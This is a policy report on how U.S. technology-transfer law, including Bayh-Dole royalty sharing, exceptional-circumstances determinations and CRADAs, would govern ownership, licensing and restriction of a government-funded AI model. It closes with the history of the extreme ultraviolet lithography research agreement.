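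The law allows a laboratory with a non-profit operator to keep most of what its inventions earn. Under section 202(c)(7) of the U.S. Code's patent title, the operator first deducts the costs of patenting and licensing, including payments to inventors. The laboratory keeps all the remaining income up to 5 percent of its annual budget. It keeps 85 percent of any income above that threshold, and the other 15 percent goes to the Treasury.

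Suppose a laboratory with a budget of $2.5 billion has $1 billion left after these deductions. Its threshold is $125 million, which leaves an excess of $875 million. The Treasury receives 15 percent of the excess, or $131.25 million. The laboratory keeps the other $868.75 million of the $1 billion.

Until September 2011, the Treasury took 75 percent of the excess, and older contracts and articles may still give that figure. Congress then changed the percentage for contractor-operated laboratories but left it at 75 percent for federal agencies, whose threshold depends on the whole agency's budget. The table applies each rule to the same amounts.

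| Rule | Treasury receives | Laboratory or agency keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit operator, current rule | $131.25 million | $868.75 million |
| Non-profit operator, before September 2011 | $656.25 million | $343.75 million |
| Federal agency with a $2.5 billion budget, current rule | $656.25 million | $343.75 million |

The operator must spend its laboratory's share on research, development and education that fit the laboratory's mission, and cannot take it as profit. The spending can include work that makes other inventions easier to license. Even with these limits, $868.75 million is more than a third of this laboratory's budget, and the laboratory would receive it without a vote in Congress. An agency that funds the laboratory would therefore have less leverage over it.

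No laboratory is close to earning this much, so the Treasury's share is mostly theoretical at present. The $125 million threshold exceeds the combined licence income of all 11 reporting agencies in fiscal year 2020.

The formula covers only subject inventions, so the contract governs income from software or weights. Energy Department contracts generally require an operator to spend that income at the laboratory too, but they apply the Treasury's share only to patent income. If the laboratory earned its $1 billion from a single licence to both patents and weights, and attributed only $100 million to the patents, it would stay below the threshold and owe the Treasury nothing. The contract should either specify how to divide income from a mixed licence or apply one percentage to all of it. A commercial operator's contract also needs terms on licence income, because section 202(c)(7) binds only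 non-profits.

### Why an AI company would want commercial rights

For the Manhattan Project, DuPont built the Hanford plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar and left the patent rights to the government. DuPont could accept these terms because it did not plan to sell plutonium. A leading AI company would be in a very different position because the government project would be developing something closely related to the company's main product.

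Suppose such a company spends $5 billion a year on training, and during government work its engineers find a method that cuts that cost by 10 percent. Using the method in its own products would save the company $500 million a year, far more than it could expect to profit from a $200 million contract. Without commercial rights, the company would also have to stop its engineers from applying what they had learned when they returned to other work, which would be difficult to do and almost impossible to prove.

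Little is public about who owns new technology under recent agreements. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and the following month it made awards of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was an "other transaction" agreement, so the parties could negotiate ownership, but the Pentagon's announcement did not include the terms they reached. The passages OpenAI published from its early 2026 agreement for classified networks mainly covered permitted uses and OpenAI's control over its safeguards.

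In simpler agreements with GSA in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access to their models for $1. The companies could not have made money from the sale, so they seem to have valued the government as a future customer and a reference for other buyers.

A company entering a state AI project would probably follow National Law Review's advice and develop its key technology with private money first. It would then ask to own any improvements, or at least to use them commercially. The project could refuse, but it would have to pay more or accept a less capable contractor. A reasonable compromise would let the company use general training methods in its own products while the government alone decided what happened to the finished model.

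### Companies that would prefer to keep the model private

Companies can also have a commercial reason to oppose release. A company with its own frontier model (one of the most capable available) would lose customers if the government published a model of similar quality. It might therefore argue, perhaps correctly, that publication was dangerous. Officials would struggle to tell how much of the argument came from concern about safety and how much from fear of competition.

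A company could also take an exclusive licence in order to leave the technology unused. In ITIF's *Comments to OMB Regarding Deregulation*, Birch Bayh recalls that Congress worried about companies licensing university technology to suppress it when it threatened their existing products. He says the march-in provisions were largely a response to that worry. No agency has ever used them to force a licence, so they offer limited protection.

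The table gives the likely interests of different companies, inferred from how each makes money. A company's public position might be different.

| Company | Weights published free | Paid licence open to many companies | Exclusive licence to one company | Model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor that built the state model | Loses its advantage | Gains if it can use the model too | Gains most as the licensee | Loses little if it can still use the methods |
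| Other company with a frontier model | Faces a free competitor | Must probably buy a licence to keep up | Gains or loses heavily, depending on who gets it | Avoids a new competitor |
| Developer without a frontier model | Gains most | Gains if it can afford the licence | Loses unless it is the licensee | Gains nothing |
| Supplier of chips or cloud computing | Gains from new demand | Gains from new demand | Gains less | Gains only from the project's own purchases |
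| Business that uses AI | Gets cheaper AI | Gets more choice | May pay more | Gains nothing |

Pressure for some kind of release would come mainly from weaker developers, hardware suppliers and the many businesses that use AI. Most of them would gain modestly and have other things to lobby for. Only a few companies could realistically win an exclusive licence, but each would have an enormous amount to gain and could spend accordingly. A company that had lobbied for an exclusive licence might also start calling the model too dangerous to release once a competitor looked likely to win the licence.

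The terms of a licence also affect how hard companies press for it. In 1989, NIH introduced a clause requiring reasonable prices for products from its joint research and exclusive licences. ITIF reports that the number of joint research agreements (CRADAs) between NIH and companies then fell until NIH dropped the clause in 1995, and rose sharply the next year. Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, said the clause had driven companies away without helping the public.

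The timing supports Varmus, but the size of the recovery is weaker evidence because NIH also began using a simpler type of CRADA for exchanging research materials at about that time, which would have raised the count anyway. The case does show that companies may turn down public technology if they dislike the conditions. An AI company could easily do so if its own model were nearly as good. If the state model were far ahead of every commercial one, it would have the greatest need for strict conditions on security and use, and companies would probably accept them.

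### The proposal to take half of university patent income

The Treasury might soon seek more from technology transfer than its present share of excess royalties. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that taxpayers should receive half the profit from university patents that come from federally funded research. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reported that he planned to begin with a few universities and then reach a "master deal" with the rest. NIST, part of his department, soon issued a funding notice that would let it require recipients to pay royalties or share revenue. In January, IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab* (2026) reported that Lutnick was urging the White House to put his proposal into an executive order.

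An executive order would face a legal obstacle because the U.S. Code requires a university to share royalties with its inventors and, after expenses, to spend the rest on scientific research or education. A general payment to the Treasury does not fit that requirement, so Congress would probably have to amend the act. The government could avoid the problem by using other transaction agreements or persuading individual universities to pay as part of a wider settlement.

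Lutnick also greatly overestimated the money. He said that a 50 percent share would pay for Social Security and that the government gives away $200 billion to $300 billion a year in grants. The Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the act, estimates in its *Bayh-Dole Bulletin* that half of all academic patent royalties would come to $1.35 billion, less than 1 percent of the grant total he cited.

Supporters have a better argument than the one about the deficit. Chan and Tierney (2026), in *Is The Government's Claim To University Patent Royalties A Better Deal*, argue that a government with a financial interest in university patents could help enforce them, make them more credible to the market and increase licensing. They point out that the government would share the income while the universities kept ownership. Their argument assumes that universities now license too little or are paid too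 little for what they license.

Opponents of a royalty share reply that the government already gets its return through taxes. Zhang reported that Stephen Ezell of ITIF put federal tax revenue from university research parks at 20 times what half of university royalties would bring. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *New Report Shows $3.3 Trillion in U.S. Economic Output from Bayh-Dole Innovation* (2026) attributes up to $3.3 trillion of output to university and non-profit research between 1996 and 2025. But the government could collect both taxes and royalties, so the case against a royalty share depends on how many licences such a share would prevent, which neither figure measures. The coalition's total also counts sales from one business to another, and its estimate of the contribution to GDP is about half as large, at $1.7 trillion.

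The Senate's version of the Bayh-Dole bill included a similar idea, a repayment clause, which the final law omitted. The Bayh-Dole Coalition says that agencies had expected to spend more on tracking the agreements than they would receive from them. This objection is persuasive for thousands of small university licences, but it would be much weaker for a state AI project with one very valuable model and a handful of licensees, whose payments would be easy to track.

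### Running public research like a venture fund

Issues in Science and Technology proposes a profit-sharing system that partly follows the logic of a venture fund, which expects most of its investments to fail and relies on a few large successes. Unlike a venture fund, the government would take no shares in companies. A start-up would use a federally funded patent free until it had recovered its initial expenses, then pay perhaps 5 to 10 percent of net profits until it had repaid some multiple of the public investment. A very successful company, such as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, would pay about 20 percent of its profits until the original patents expired.

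Under this plan, an AI company with $2 billion in annual profit from the project's technology would owe the government about $400 million a year. But the payments depend on patents, so a company could owe very little if it built its business on the project's model weights without using a patented method. The plan would need a separate payment for using the model itself, with its own end date.

The federal government has already gone further and taken shares in companies. In July, Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Commerce Dept to demand equity from 7 tech companies* that the Commerce Department planned to require shares from seven companies in return for development funding. The Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* counts 41 companies in its record of government ownership, 27 of them through Commerce deals. Pure Lithium refused when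 the department asked for 51 percent of its shares, and offered 9.9 percent instead. Cato also doubts the legal basis for taking shares, because the CHIPS Act of 2022, which the administration often cites, does not expressly authorise Commerce to take them in companies it funds.

New York City has tried a milder version with New York University. It gave the university $29.2 million towards a quantum technology laboratory in return for a share of revenue, and the university is adding $255 million (Custer, 2026, *Mamdani Unveils New Model for Tech Transfer*). It is too early to know what the city will earn.

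Joseph Allen, who runs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, calls the venture fund model a profoundly bad idea in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026). A state AI project would add another difficulty, because a venture fund makes money when a company sells more, while the project might need licensees of a dangerous model to sell less or stop altogether.

### Whether the Treasury would become another party pressing for licences

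Under current law, the Treasury's share of licence income probably does little to push publicly funded AI models into commercial use. The Treasury does not negotiate licences, and money that reaches its general account does not increase the budget of the officials who do. The laboratory's 85 percent is therefore a stronger incentive than the Treasury's 15 percent. Congress could reduce the pressure to license by sending more of the income to the Treasury, because the laboratory would gain less from a large deal.

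The answer changes if an agency keeps the money or a minister-level official has promised a return. IPWatchdog's *Government Taking a Cut of University Royalties Would Threaten Bayh-Dole’s ROI* (2025) has already used government income as an argument for looser licensing terms. It urged the administration to drop NIH's rule on affordability plans if it wanted more royalties, noting that NIH's royalties go directly to the government. The same argument would apply to security conditions on an AI model, which would also reduce the number of willing licensees and the price they would pay.

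Budget procedure could increase the pressure to license the model. If Congress counted expected licence income towards the cost of a state AI project, a later decision to withhold the model would create a budget shortfall. The officials who made that decision would have to explain the shortfall as well as the danger. Congress should therefore fund the project in full and treat any licence income as extra.

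If the government earned royalties, it would gain from any paid licence but not from publishing a model for free or withholding it. If it instead owned shares in an AI company, it would gain most from a licence that helped that company against its competitors. For example, if the government owned 10 percent of a company and an exclusive licence added $5 billion to the company's value, the government's shares would gain $500 million. A non-exclusive licence to all the company's competitors might add almost nothing. An agency that owned shares in one AI company would therefore be a poor judge of whether that company deserved an exclusive licence.

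### How far conflict-of-interest rules reach

Federal employees face the strictest rules. A criminal law, section 208 of Title 18, bars them from taking part in a government decision that would affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. A NIST scientist interviewing at an AI company could not help decide whether it received a licence. After leaving the government, an employee who had worked on that licence could never represent the company before the government on the same matter, but could still help it build products with the technology.

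Royalties make these rules harder to apply, because Congress deliberately gave inventors a financial interest in licensing. Congress also allows current and former laboratory employees to help commercialise their own inventions, within their agency's standards of conduct. An annotated copy of the U.S. Code lists Justice Department opinions from 1993 and 2000 on how ethics law applies to inventors' royalties. A government AI project could avoid most of the difficulty by letting inventors give technical advice about their methods but not vote on whether to release them.

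Section 208 does not cover employees of an operating contractor, but a note in the U.S. Code sets conflict-of-interest terms for their work on CRADAs. An employee with a substantial role in an agreement generally cannot have a financial interest in the partner, unless the employee discloses it and the agency finds it too small to matter. The Energy Department's standard contract also covers spin-outs. The operator needs approval before it grants an exclusive licence to anyone who worked at the laboratory in the previous two years, or to a company in which that person is a principal. It also needs approval to license its own corporate affiliates.

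Federal purchasing rules on conflicts of interest are meant to prevent a contractor from writing the requirements for work it will bid on or evaluating its own products. They could stop an AI company from advising the project under contract on whether its competitors should get the model, but not from lobbying Congress on the same question. The rules do not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, so a project that used those agreements would have to write its own conflict rules.

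None of these rules treats an institution's financial interest as a conflict of interest. A federal scientist with $20,000 of stock in a company would normally have to stay out of a decision to license a model to it. But the director of a contractor-operated laboratory that stood to keep $868.75 million could recommend the licence without breaking any ethics rule, and so could an official whose department owned part of the company. The project's statute would have to give the decision to people whose budgets did not depend on the outcome, and require them to disclose publicly any government shareholding in the companies that applied.

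## Restricting the transfer of a model

Officials with no financial stake in a release would still need the legal power to refuse one. Technology transfer law contains five provisions an agency could use to do so. Three change who owns an invention, and the other two concern invention paperwork and joint research. An agency can also use powers outside technology transfer law, namely classification, patent secrecy orders and export controls.

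| Exit | Who decides | What they must find | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional-circumstances determination | The funding agency | Restricting the contractor's title will better promote the Bayh-Dole Act's objectives | NIST can object; the contractor can appeal within the agency and then to a court |
| Intelligence exception | A government authority that conducts foreign intelligence or counterintelligence | Restricting title is necessary to protect the security of that work | The contractor can appeal; NIST receives nothing |
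| Naval propulsion and weapons exception | The Energy Department | The contract is for running a facility devoted mainly to those programmes, and the restriction covers only inventions from them | NIST can object; the contractor can appeal |
| Withholding an invention disclosure | The agency that holds it | The government owns or may own a right in the invention | A court, if someone sues for the records |
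| Refusing or narrowing a CRADA | The agency head or a deputy | Nothing specific | The CRADA law provides no review |

The exception for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) is the only one that lets the government withhold model weights from a company, and it applies only when the company seeks them through joint research. In other cases, the government can control the weights only through the contract.

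### Removing a contractor's title

An exceptional-circumstances determination lets an agency restrict or remove a contractor's right to own its subject inventions. Christian explains in *Should the DoD Go Marching-in?* that agencies make these determinations in advance and include them in the request for proposals, so bidders know the terms. This power therefore doesn't help an agency that discovers after the work is done that a training method is dangerous.

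The agency has to show that its restriction serves the objectives of the Bayh-Dole Act better than the standard terms would. The U.S. Code (2012) lists these objectives in section 200, and most of them concern getting inventions into use through free competition, small business participation and commercial development by American industry. The list does not include safety, so an agency that wanted to withhold a model's methods would have to rely on the passages about meeting the government's own needs and protecting the public from "unreasonable use" of inventions. Congress probably had monopolists in mind when it wrote the latter passage, but using a method to build a tool for attacking hospitals is surely unreasonable too.

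The federal regulations in eCFR's *Rights to Inventions Made by Nonprofit Organizations and Small Business Firms* (1987) require the agency to write down the facts and explain specifically how its terms would serve the act's objectives. The agency gives the contractor a copy and sends another to the Director of NIST within 30 days after the award. NIST can recommend changes but cannot overrule the agency, and if NIST ran the AI project, it would be commenting on its own decision. The White House's procurement policy office has more power because the U.S. Code allows it to ban whole classes of determinations if agencies misuse them.

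The agency must also keep the standard patent clause and change only what the problem requires. If the danger is limited to one field of use, the contractor may be entitled to rights in the others.

When a determination rests on national security, the contractor regains the right to own the invention on the standard terms unless the agency classifies it within six months of the contractor's report. At the Energy Department, a lawful ban on unauthorised dissemination has the same effect as classification, but the department's main power over unclassified information concerns nuclear facilities and weapons. Suppose engineers report a training method on 1 March and the safety review lasts until October. The contractor could elect title from the start of September, and its patent application would normally make the method public. This exception therefore suits secrets that the government is ready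 to classify quickly better than methods that are dangerous but unclassified.

An agency might try to avoid the limit by basing its determination on unreasonable use and not mentioning national security. The contractor would reply that the agency's real reason was national security, and the agency's own written analysis might prove the contractor right.

The contractor has 30 working days to appeal. If the facts are in dispute, the agency head, or someone senior to the official who made the determination, should decide within about 15 weeks. After that the contractor can go to the Court of Federal Claims. Work continues on the agency's terms during the appeal. But if the contractor wins, the agreement changes retroactively from its first day, and an agency that had already licensed the contractor's methods could have licensed property it did not own.

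A contractor can also accept the determination and later ask for title to a particular invention. The agency has 90 days to decide whether its original reasons apply to that invention. It can return the title with conditions, which may suit an AI project better than a choice between full ownership and none. For example, a company could own a method for training models on laboratory data, provided it never used the method on data about dangerous pathogens.

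Removing the contractor's title does not by itself keep an invention out of commercial use. The government becomes the owner, and a new agency head could license the invention to a company that the last one had refused. Under another part of the standard clause, the contractor also normally keeps a free, non-exclusive licence to use the invention in its own business. An AI company that lost title could therefore keep using the method in its commercial models unless the agency had also justified removing that licence.

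Agencies have even used this exception to spread research. Christian describes how the National Cancer Institute used exceptional-circumstances clauses to put gene sequences in the public domain, which stopped its contractors from patenting them. A state AI project could do the same with safety tests that it wanted every developer to use. Christian thinks the exception suits basic research better than late development, because few companies will pay to finish a product they cannot patent. Losing patent rights should matter more to a start-up than to a leading AI company, which would gain a good deal just from using a method.

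### How the Energy Department covered nearly all its research

To keep manufacturing in the United States, the Energy Department made a single determination in June 2021 for inventions from all its science and energy programmes, including work under the contracts for running its laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Technology Made in China* explains that the department considered the act's manufacturing rule inadequate because it covers only exclusive licences to use and sell an invention in the United States. Under that rule, an owner could make its products abroad or license several companies to do so.

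The Department of Energy (2021) showed that domestic manufacturing was one of the act's stated objectives. It then gave evidence that the standard terms were failing, including the loss of nearly a third of American manufacturing jobs since 2001 and the move abroad of solar and semiconductor production. It noted that it had already tried narrower determinations, for energy efficiency and renewable energy in 2013 and for cybersecurity and quantum technology in 2020. It justified covering all technologies by arguing that nobody could predict which would matter next. It left contractors with title to their inventions and added only one new provision.

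Under that provision, any product that contains an invention or is made using it must be manufactured substantially in the United States unless the contractor can show that this is not commercially feasible. If the contractor sells the invention, grants exclusive rights in it or comes under new control, the transfer is suspended until the department approves it in writing. A contractor that breaks the manufacturing rule can lose its title to the invention.

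The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the DOE Determination of Exceptional Circumstances under the Bayh-Dole Act* (November 2021) explains how contracting officers should include the provision in grants and similar awards. The determination did not affect large companies, because the department already imposed a similar requirement when it waived its claim to their inventions.

The IPWatchdog opinion piece that attacked the department's nuclear licensing policy also attacks this determination, claiming that the department used a radio report about a laboratory technology that had gone to China as an excuse to take control of licensing. The department's evidence about lost factories is stronger than this suggests, and contractors did keep ownership. But circumstances that justify changing the terms for nearly all of an agency's civilian research are hard to call exceptional. The department's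 best answer is that it can leave the provision out of any agreement, and that it expected to do so for some basic science. This makes the determination more flexible, though each programme office has to remember to use this option.

A government AI project could use the same argument about prediction, since developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. The rest of the precedent is less helpful because the department wanted inventions to reach the market through American factories, which is the act's purpose. An agency that wanted to keep a method off the market would find its analysis much harder to write.

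The suspension of transfers is worth copying because it gives the agency a veto without making it the owner. A drafter would need to change it in several ways:

- It covers only inventions, so the contract needs a matching term for the weights and code.
- It allows a non-exclusive licence without approval if the licensee accepts the same terms, so an AI version should cover every licence.
- The department may relax its provision if that would promote commercial use. For a dangerous model, the applicant should have to show that the transfer is safe.

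### When the work serves intelligence or weapons

An authority other than the agency funding the research can invoke the intelligence exception. For example, an intelligence service could restrict title in a contract funded by a Pentagon research office. The six-month limit does not apply, and the procurement policy office cannot restrict the exception by regulation. According to PolicyRisk, the act also does not require anyone to disclose intelligence sources or methods.

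The finding, however, must concern the security of intelligence activities. A model that sorts intercepted messages would probably qualify, because its training methods might reveal what analysts look for. A science model that could help someone design a pathogen would qualify only if its release would expose intelligence work.

The weapons exception depends on which programme funded the invention. At a facility that works mainly on nuclear weapons, the contractor must state within 90 days of reporting an invention whether it came from a weapons or naval propulsion programme. If the contractor says nothing, the government gets title to the invention. If the contractor says the invention came from other work, the contracting officer has 60 days to disagree in writing, and the contractor then has another 60 days to file a claim. The weapons terms apply to the invention until the dispute is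 over.

This procedure favours the government when the facts are unclear, but it cannot make scientific work count as weapons work. If the Energy Department's science office paid for a general-purpose model at Los Alamos, the training methods would probably fall outside the exception, even if weapons designers later used the model every day. At Argonne or Oak Ridge, which are mainly science laboratories, the exception would not apply. The department could strengthen its claim by paying for part of the training from its weapons budget, but only if the weapons programme needed the work, because an agency can lawfully spend an appropriation only on its intended purpose.

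### Withholding documents and refusing joint research

Section 205 and its regulations keep a contractor's invention report out of public-records releases only while the contractor can still file its first patent application. The agency must also refuse public-records requests for the application, though this protects little once the Patent Office has published it. The regulations let the agency share the application in confidence with other agencies and their contractors. In a project with several AI companies, one company's engineers might therefore be able to read a rival's unpublished application unless the agreement limits access.

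Agencies have more freedom over joint research. The U.S. Code says an agency "may permit" its laboratories to sign CRADAs, so it could exclude frontier models from all of them without making a finding. If it rejects or changes an individual agreement, it must give the laboratory's director a written explanation, but it has no obligation to the company. It can also approve the research but exclude the model, or narrow the field in which the partner can demand an exclusive licence. Congress has already excluded the naval propulsion programme's facilities from the CRADA law, which is a precedent for excluding an AI site by statute.

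A company that is refused a CRADA could instead hire the scientists, license an older patent or apply for time on the laboratory's supercomputer as an outside user. Under the eCFR, ordinary use of a government facility is not a funding agreement. So if the company trained its own model that way, the government would have no Bayh-Dole rights in the methods and no title to restrict. Any limits on the model would have to be in the user agreement.

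Approving a CRADA can also give a partner more than the agency intended. When a laboratory brings in another contractor to do the laboratory's share of the joint research, a special clause lets the government make that contractor negotiate with the CRADA partner over rights in the contractor's inventions. If they fail to agree, the partner gets an option to license those inventions on the same terms as the government's own inventions. An AI company that thought it was working only for the government could then have to license its method to a competitor. The project should settle these rights before the contractor starts work.

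### One finished model in three set-ups

Suppose a project has finished a general-purpose model for scientific research. Late in testing, its staff discover that the model can also find serious flaws in the software that controls power stations. Nobody has classified the model. The project has a file of weights, the training code and two new training methods that could qualify for patents.

If a university runs a national laboratory for the Energy Department and the department's science office paid for the model, the university could elect title to both methods and license them to companies. It could also license the code once the department allowed it to claim copyright. The university's management contract would determine who could license the weights, but an older contract might not mention them.

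The weapons exception would not apply, because science money paid for the work. The department could have made an exceptional-circumstances determination, but only before the work began. The regulations let an agency apply one to a single task order (a separately defined piece of work under a larger contract), even one added years after the original award. The department could therefore have put the model under special terms without changing the terms for the rest of the laboratory's research. By the time the testers found the problem, it was too late to do this. The department could still refuse CRADAs and withhold any permissions the contract required, and it could rely on the university's wish to keep running the laboratory.

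If a company ran the laboratory, the department would not need a determination, because it could refuse to waive its claim to the methods, or waive it only on conditions.

A consortium of three AI companies could build the model for the Pentagon under other transaction agreements, starting from a model that one of them already owned. Bayh-Dole would not apply, so there would be no default owner and no statutory exit. If the agreements did not cover ownership, each company would probably own its engineers' inventions, and any co-owner of a method could license it. The company whose servers held the weights would control them in practice.

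The Pentagon could use a statutory exception only if it used ordinary research contracts. The Energy Department would start from a stronger position, because the U.S. Code leaves in place its older claim to large companies' inventions. But the department notes that its technology investment agreements, a type of other transaction, are outside Bayh-Dole.

The original model is the biggest problem, because a company that had followed National Law Review's advice on private funding would already own most of what the government wanted to restrict. It could leave the project with its original model and retrain it for the commercial market. The agreement would need to specify which methods and data the company could then use. It should also bind every subcontractor, just as the Department of Energy (2023) applied its manufacturing rule to all recipients and subrecipients of an award.

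**A new agency.** Congress could create an agency that trains the model mainly with its own employees and hires contractors for some of the work. The agency would own its employees' inventions and could license them or refuse to. It would have no US copyright in the code its employees wrote, and it would control the weights only as long as it kept them secret. But Bayh-Dole applies to the funding agreements of every federal agency except the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, so a contractor that invented one of the two methods could elect title to it and license it to anyone.

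Congress could change this in the agency's founding statute, but the statute should specifically cite Bayh-Dole and claim precedence over it. Under the U.S. Code, Bayh-Dole prevails over any later act that does not do both. A statute that merely gave the agency "control of all inventions" would leave its contractors with a good argument for keeping their titles. A court might still follow a clearly conflicting later law, because one Congress cannot bind the next, but a single sentence in the statute would remove the need to rely on that. The statute should cite Stevenson-Wydler too. PolicyRisk explains that Stevenson-Wydler overrides Bayh-Dole where the two acts require different owners. Stevenson-Wydler also contains the rule that can give a shelved invention to the employee who made it.

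| | National laboratory run by a university | Consortium under other transaction agreements | New agency with its own statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could license the methods by default | The university | Whoever the agreements name; if they are silent, probably each company | The agency for its employees' inventions, and contractors for their own |
| Who controls the weights by default | Whoever the management contract names | In practice, the company that holds the file | The agency, while they stay secret |
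| Exit available | A determination for the task order, made in advance; refusal of CRADAs | None in Bayh-Dole; only the agreements' own terms | Whatever Congress enacts; a determination for contractors if it enacts nothing |
| What the exit leaves open | Unclassified methods return to the university after six months if the reason was national security | The original model, and companies that withdraw | Staff who leave, and later changes to the statute |
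| What to write before work begins | A separate task order, a determination, and a rule that nobody releases the weights without written approval | One licensor, one place for the weights, and terms for a company that leaves or changes owner | Precedence over both acts, a public-records exemption, and a named official who decides on releases |

The new agency would have the firmest control, but Congress could take years to create it, and the existing rules would apply to inventions made in the meantime. If the work cannot wait, a laboratory is probably safer than a consortium. The department can decide on its restrictions before it assigns the work, and the laboratory's operator, which depends on the department for its contract, is unlikely to refuse them. The Pentagon would have to negotiate the same restrictions with companies that could decline to take part.

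### How much to transfer

An agency with the power to refuse a release can withhold the model completely, transfer only the products the model helps make, let outsiders use the model on the project's own servers, or give copies of the weights to vetted firms.

Withholding a model entirely makes sense when giving it to even a careful customer would create too much risk, or when nobody yet understands what the model can do. The project can still release a withheld model later, but it cannot recover a file that has spread. While the model is withheld, hospitals, researchers and companies get no benefit from it, and outside experts cannot check the project's claims about the model's dangers.

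Withholding a model does not keep the knowledge of how to build it inside the project. An engineer may take general skill to a new employer, and California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, enforces almost no agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The clearest sign of failure would be if several members of the training team moved to one company and it then produced a model with the same unusual abilities. The project could slow this by paying key staff well and limiting how many people know the whole method. Another warning sign is a growing number of official copies, as agencies ask for the weights and pass them to their contractors. Once commercial models can do the same things, withholding the project's model no longer protects anybody.

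The project could keep the model and transfer only products derived from it, such as a list of promising battery materials or a report that helps a software company repair a flaw. Reviewers can judge each product separately, which is far easier than predicting every use of a general model. This is probably the best starting point for a science model that has turned out to be good at finding flaws in power station software. But the public benefits only from problems that the project chooses to work on, and a busy project may neglect most problems. A company may also want a patent before it will pay to develop a new material. US law requires a human inventor, so the project should record what its scientists contributed.

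The danger is that derived products gradually become more general. A small model that only predicts how a battery ages is a derived product, but releasing a smaller model trained to imitate the main model's answers on every subject is close to releasing the main model itself. The project should test each derived model for the abilities that made the original dangerous. If scores on these tests rise from one product to the next, the policy is failing. It is also a bad sign if reviewers never reject a product.

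Controlled access brings wider benefits because outsiders choose the questions. The project keeps the weights, records what each user does and can close an account within minutes. It can also tighten the safeguards for everyone at once when testers find a new problem. This works well if the danger lies in a few recognisable uses, such as looking for flaws in somebody else's control systems, but badly if a single answer could cause great harm, because closing the account afterwards would not undo the harm.

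Users can also copy some of the model's abilities by collecting its answers and training their own model on them. A customer that sends millions of varied questions unrelated to its stated research may be doing this. The project should also compare each renewed permission with the original. If a customer joined to study crop diseases and its third renewal covers "biological research", the permission now restricts very little. The project can also undermine its own restrictions, for example by adding users so quickly that nobody reads the records.

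Licences give vetted firms a copy of the weights. A power company could then run the model on its own network without sending details of its control systems to anyone else, and a drug company could train it further on confidential data. Several licensees could compete, and the project would not have to pay for their computing. However, each copy is another target for thieves, and cancelling a licence doesn't erase the file. This degree of transfer suits models whose theft would be harmful but not disastrous.

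Such a licence usually fails through field-of-use creep, in which a series of small changes turns a narrow permission into a broad one. Suppose a security firm receives the model to look for flaws in its own software. It asks to include software it maintains for customers, then software its customers buy from others. Each request sounds reasonable, but after the last one the firm is allowed to search almost any program. The Energy Department's manufacturing provision allows exceptions for particular products, fields and periods, and officials who judged each exception separately could easily miss the total effect. An AI licence should therefore require a safety review of the whole permission whenever anyone asks to widen it. The project should also watch for licensees that change owners, lose their security staff or cannot say how many copies they have.

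A project can apply these choices to different parts of its work and change them over time. Loosening a restriction is much easier than tightening one, so a project that is unsure should begin with derived products and add controlled access after testing. Before the first transfer, it should write down the warning signs and name the person who must act on them, because a licensee that has already built a business on the model will have a strong reason to dispute what counts as a warning sign.

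## What happened when laboratories licensed sensitive technology

Federal agencies have been releasing, selling and withholding sensitive technology since the Manhattan Project. Four well-known releases give some idea of where the pressure to release it came from, and that pressure often had little to do with the technology transfer statutes. These cases can't be used to calculate how often sensitive technology is released, because successful releases become famous while withheld work mostly stays secret.

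### Chip-making with extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography, and a shorter wavelength lets them print finer lines. They now make the most advanced AI chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which began in the late 1980s at Energy Department laboratories as part of the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*, researchers at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore saw that their defence work might be useful for making chips. They found industrial partners some months before Congress let contractor-operated laboratories sign cooperative research agreements (CRADAs) in 1989.

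By the mid-1990s the laboratories were short of money for the work. Schacht and McLoughlin (1998), in *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*, a briefing for Congress, explain that budget cuts had made American chip companies fear losing the technology altogether. In March 1997 Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices, through a joint company, EUV LLC, signed a CRADA with Sandia, Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley and agreed to pay $250 million over three years. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that this covered all the laboratories' costs, and that other American companies could join for at least $5 million.

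The CRADA law made this deal possible, but budget cuts and industry demand explain why it happened. Sandia Lab News credits Rick Stulen, a Sandia researcher, with developing the agreement, which it values at $300 million. The higher figure may include money from a later extension.

The agreement became controversial because EUV LLC was negotiating licences with several equipment makers, including Nikon of Japan. Schacht and McLoughlin report that Nikon had half the world market for steppers, the machines that project the circuit pattern, and that its Japanese rival Canon had another 29 percent. American companies together had less than 10 percent. Critics said that the deal would give taxpayer-funded technology to a foreign competitor and might destroy what remained of the American industry. Supporters replied that the companies paying for the research should be free to choose the best supplier.

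Supporters had the better legal argument. The CRADA law's preference for American manufacturing doesn't exclude foreign companies. Energy Department policy also allowed exceptions for partners that promised other benefits to the American economy, such as investment or jobs. Export controls applied to the results.

ASML, not Nikon, ended up making the machines. Photonics Online's *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team* reported in June 1999 that the Dutch company, which had about a tenth of the stepper market, had signed a contract to join the programme. Trade publications said at the time that ASML had promised to do some of its research and manufacturing in the United States and buy many of its parts there. The programme ran for six years instead of three (Gwyn and Wurm, *EUV LLC*, 2008). Sandia Lab News lists Micron, IBM and the German chipmaker Infineon among its later members. ASML bought Silicon Valley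 Group, an American competitor, in 2001, and became the only company to sell EUV machines. Chipmakers did not use them for mass production until around 2019.

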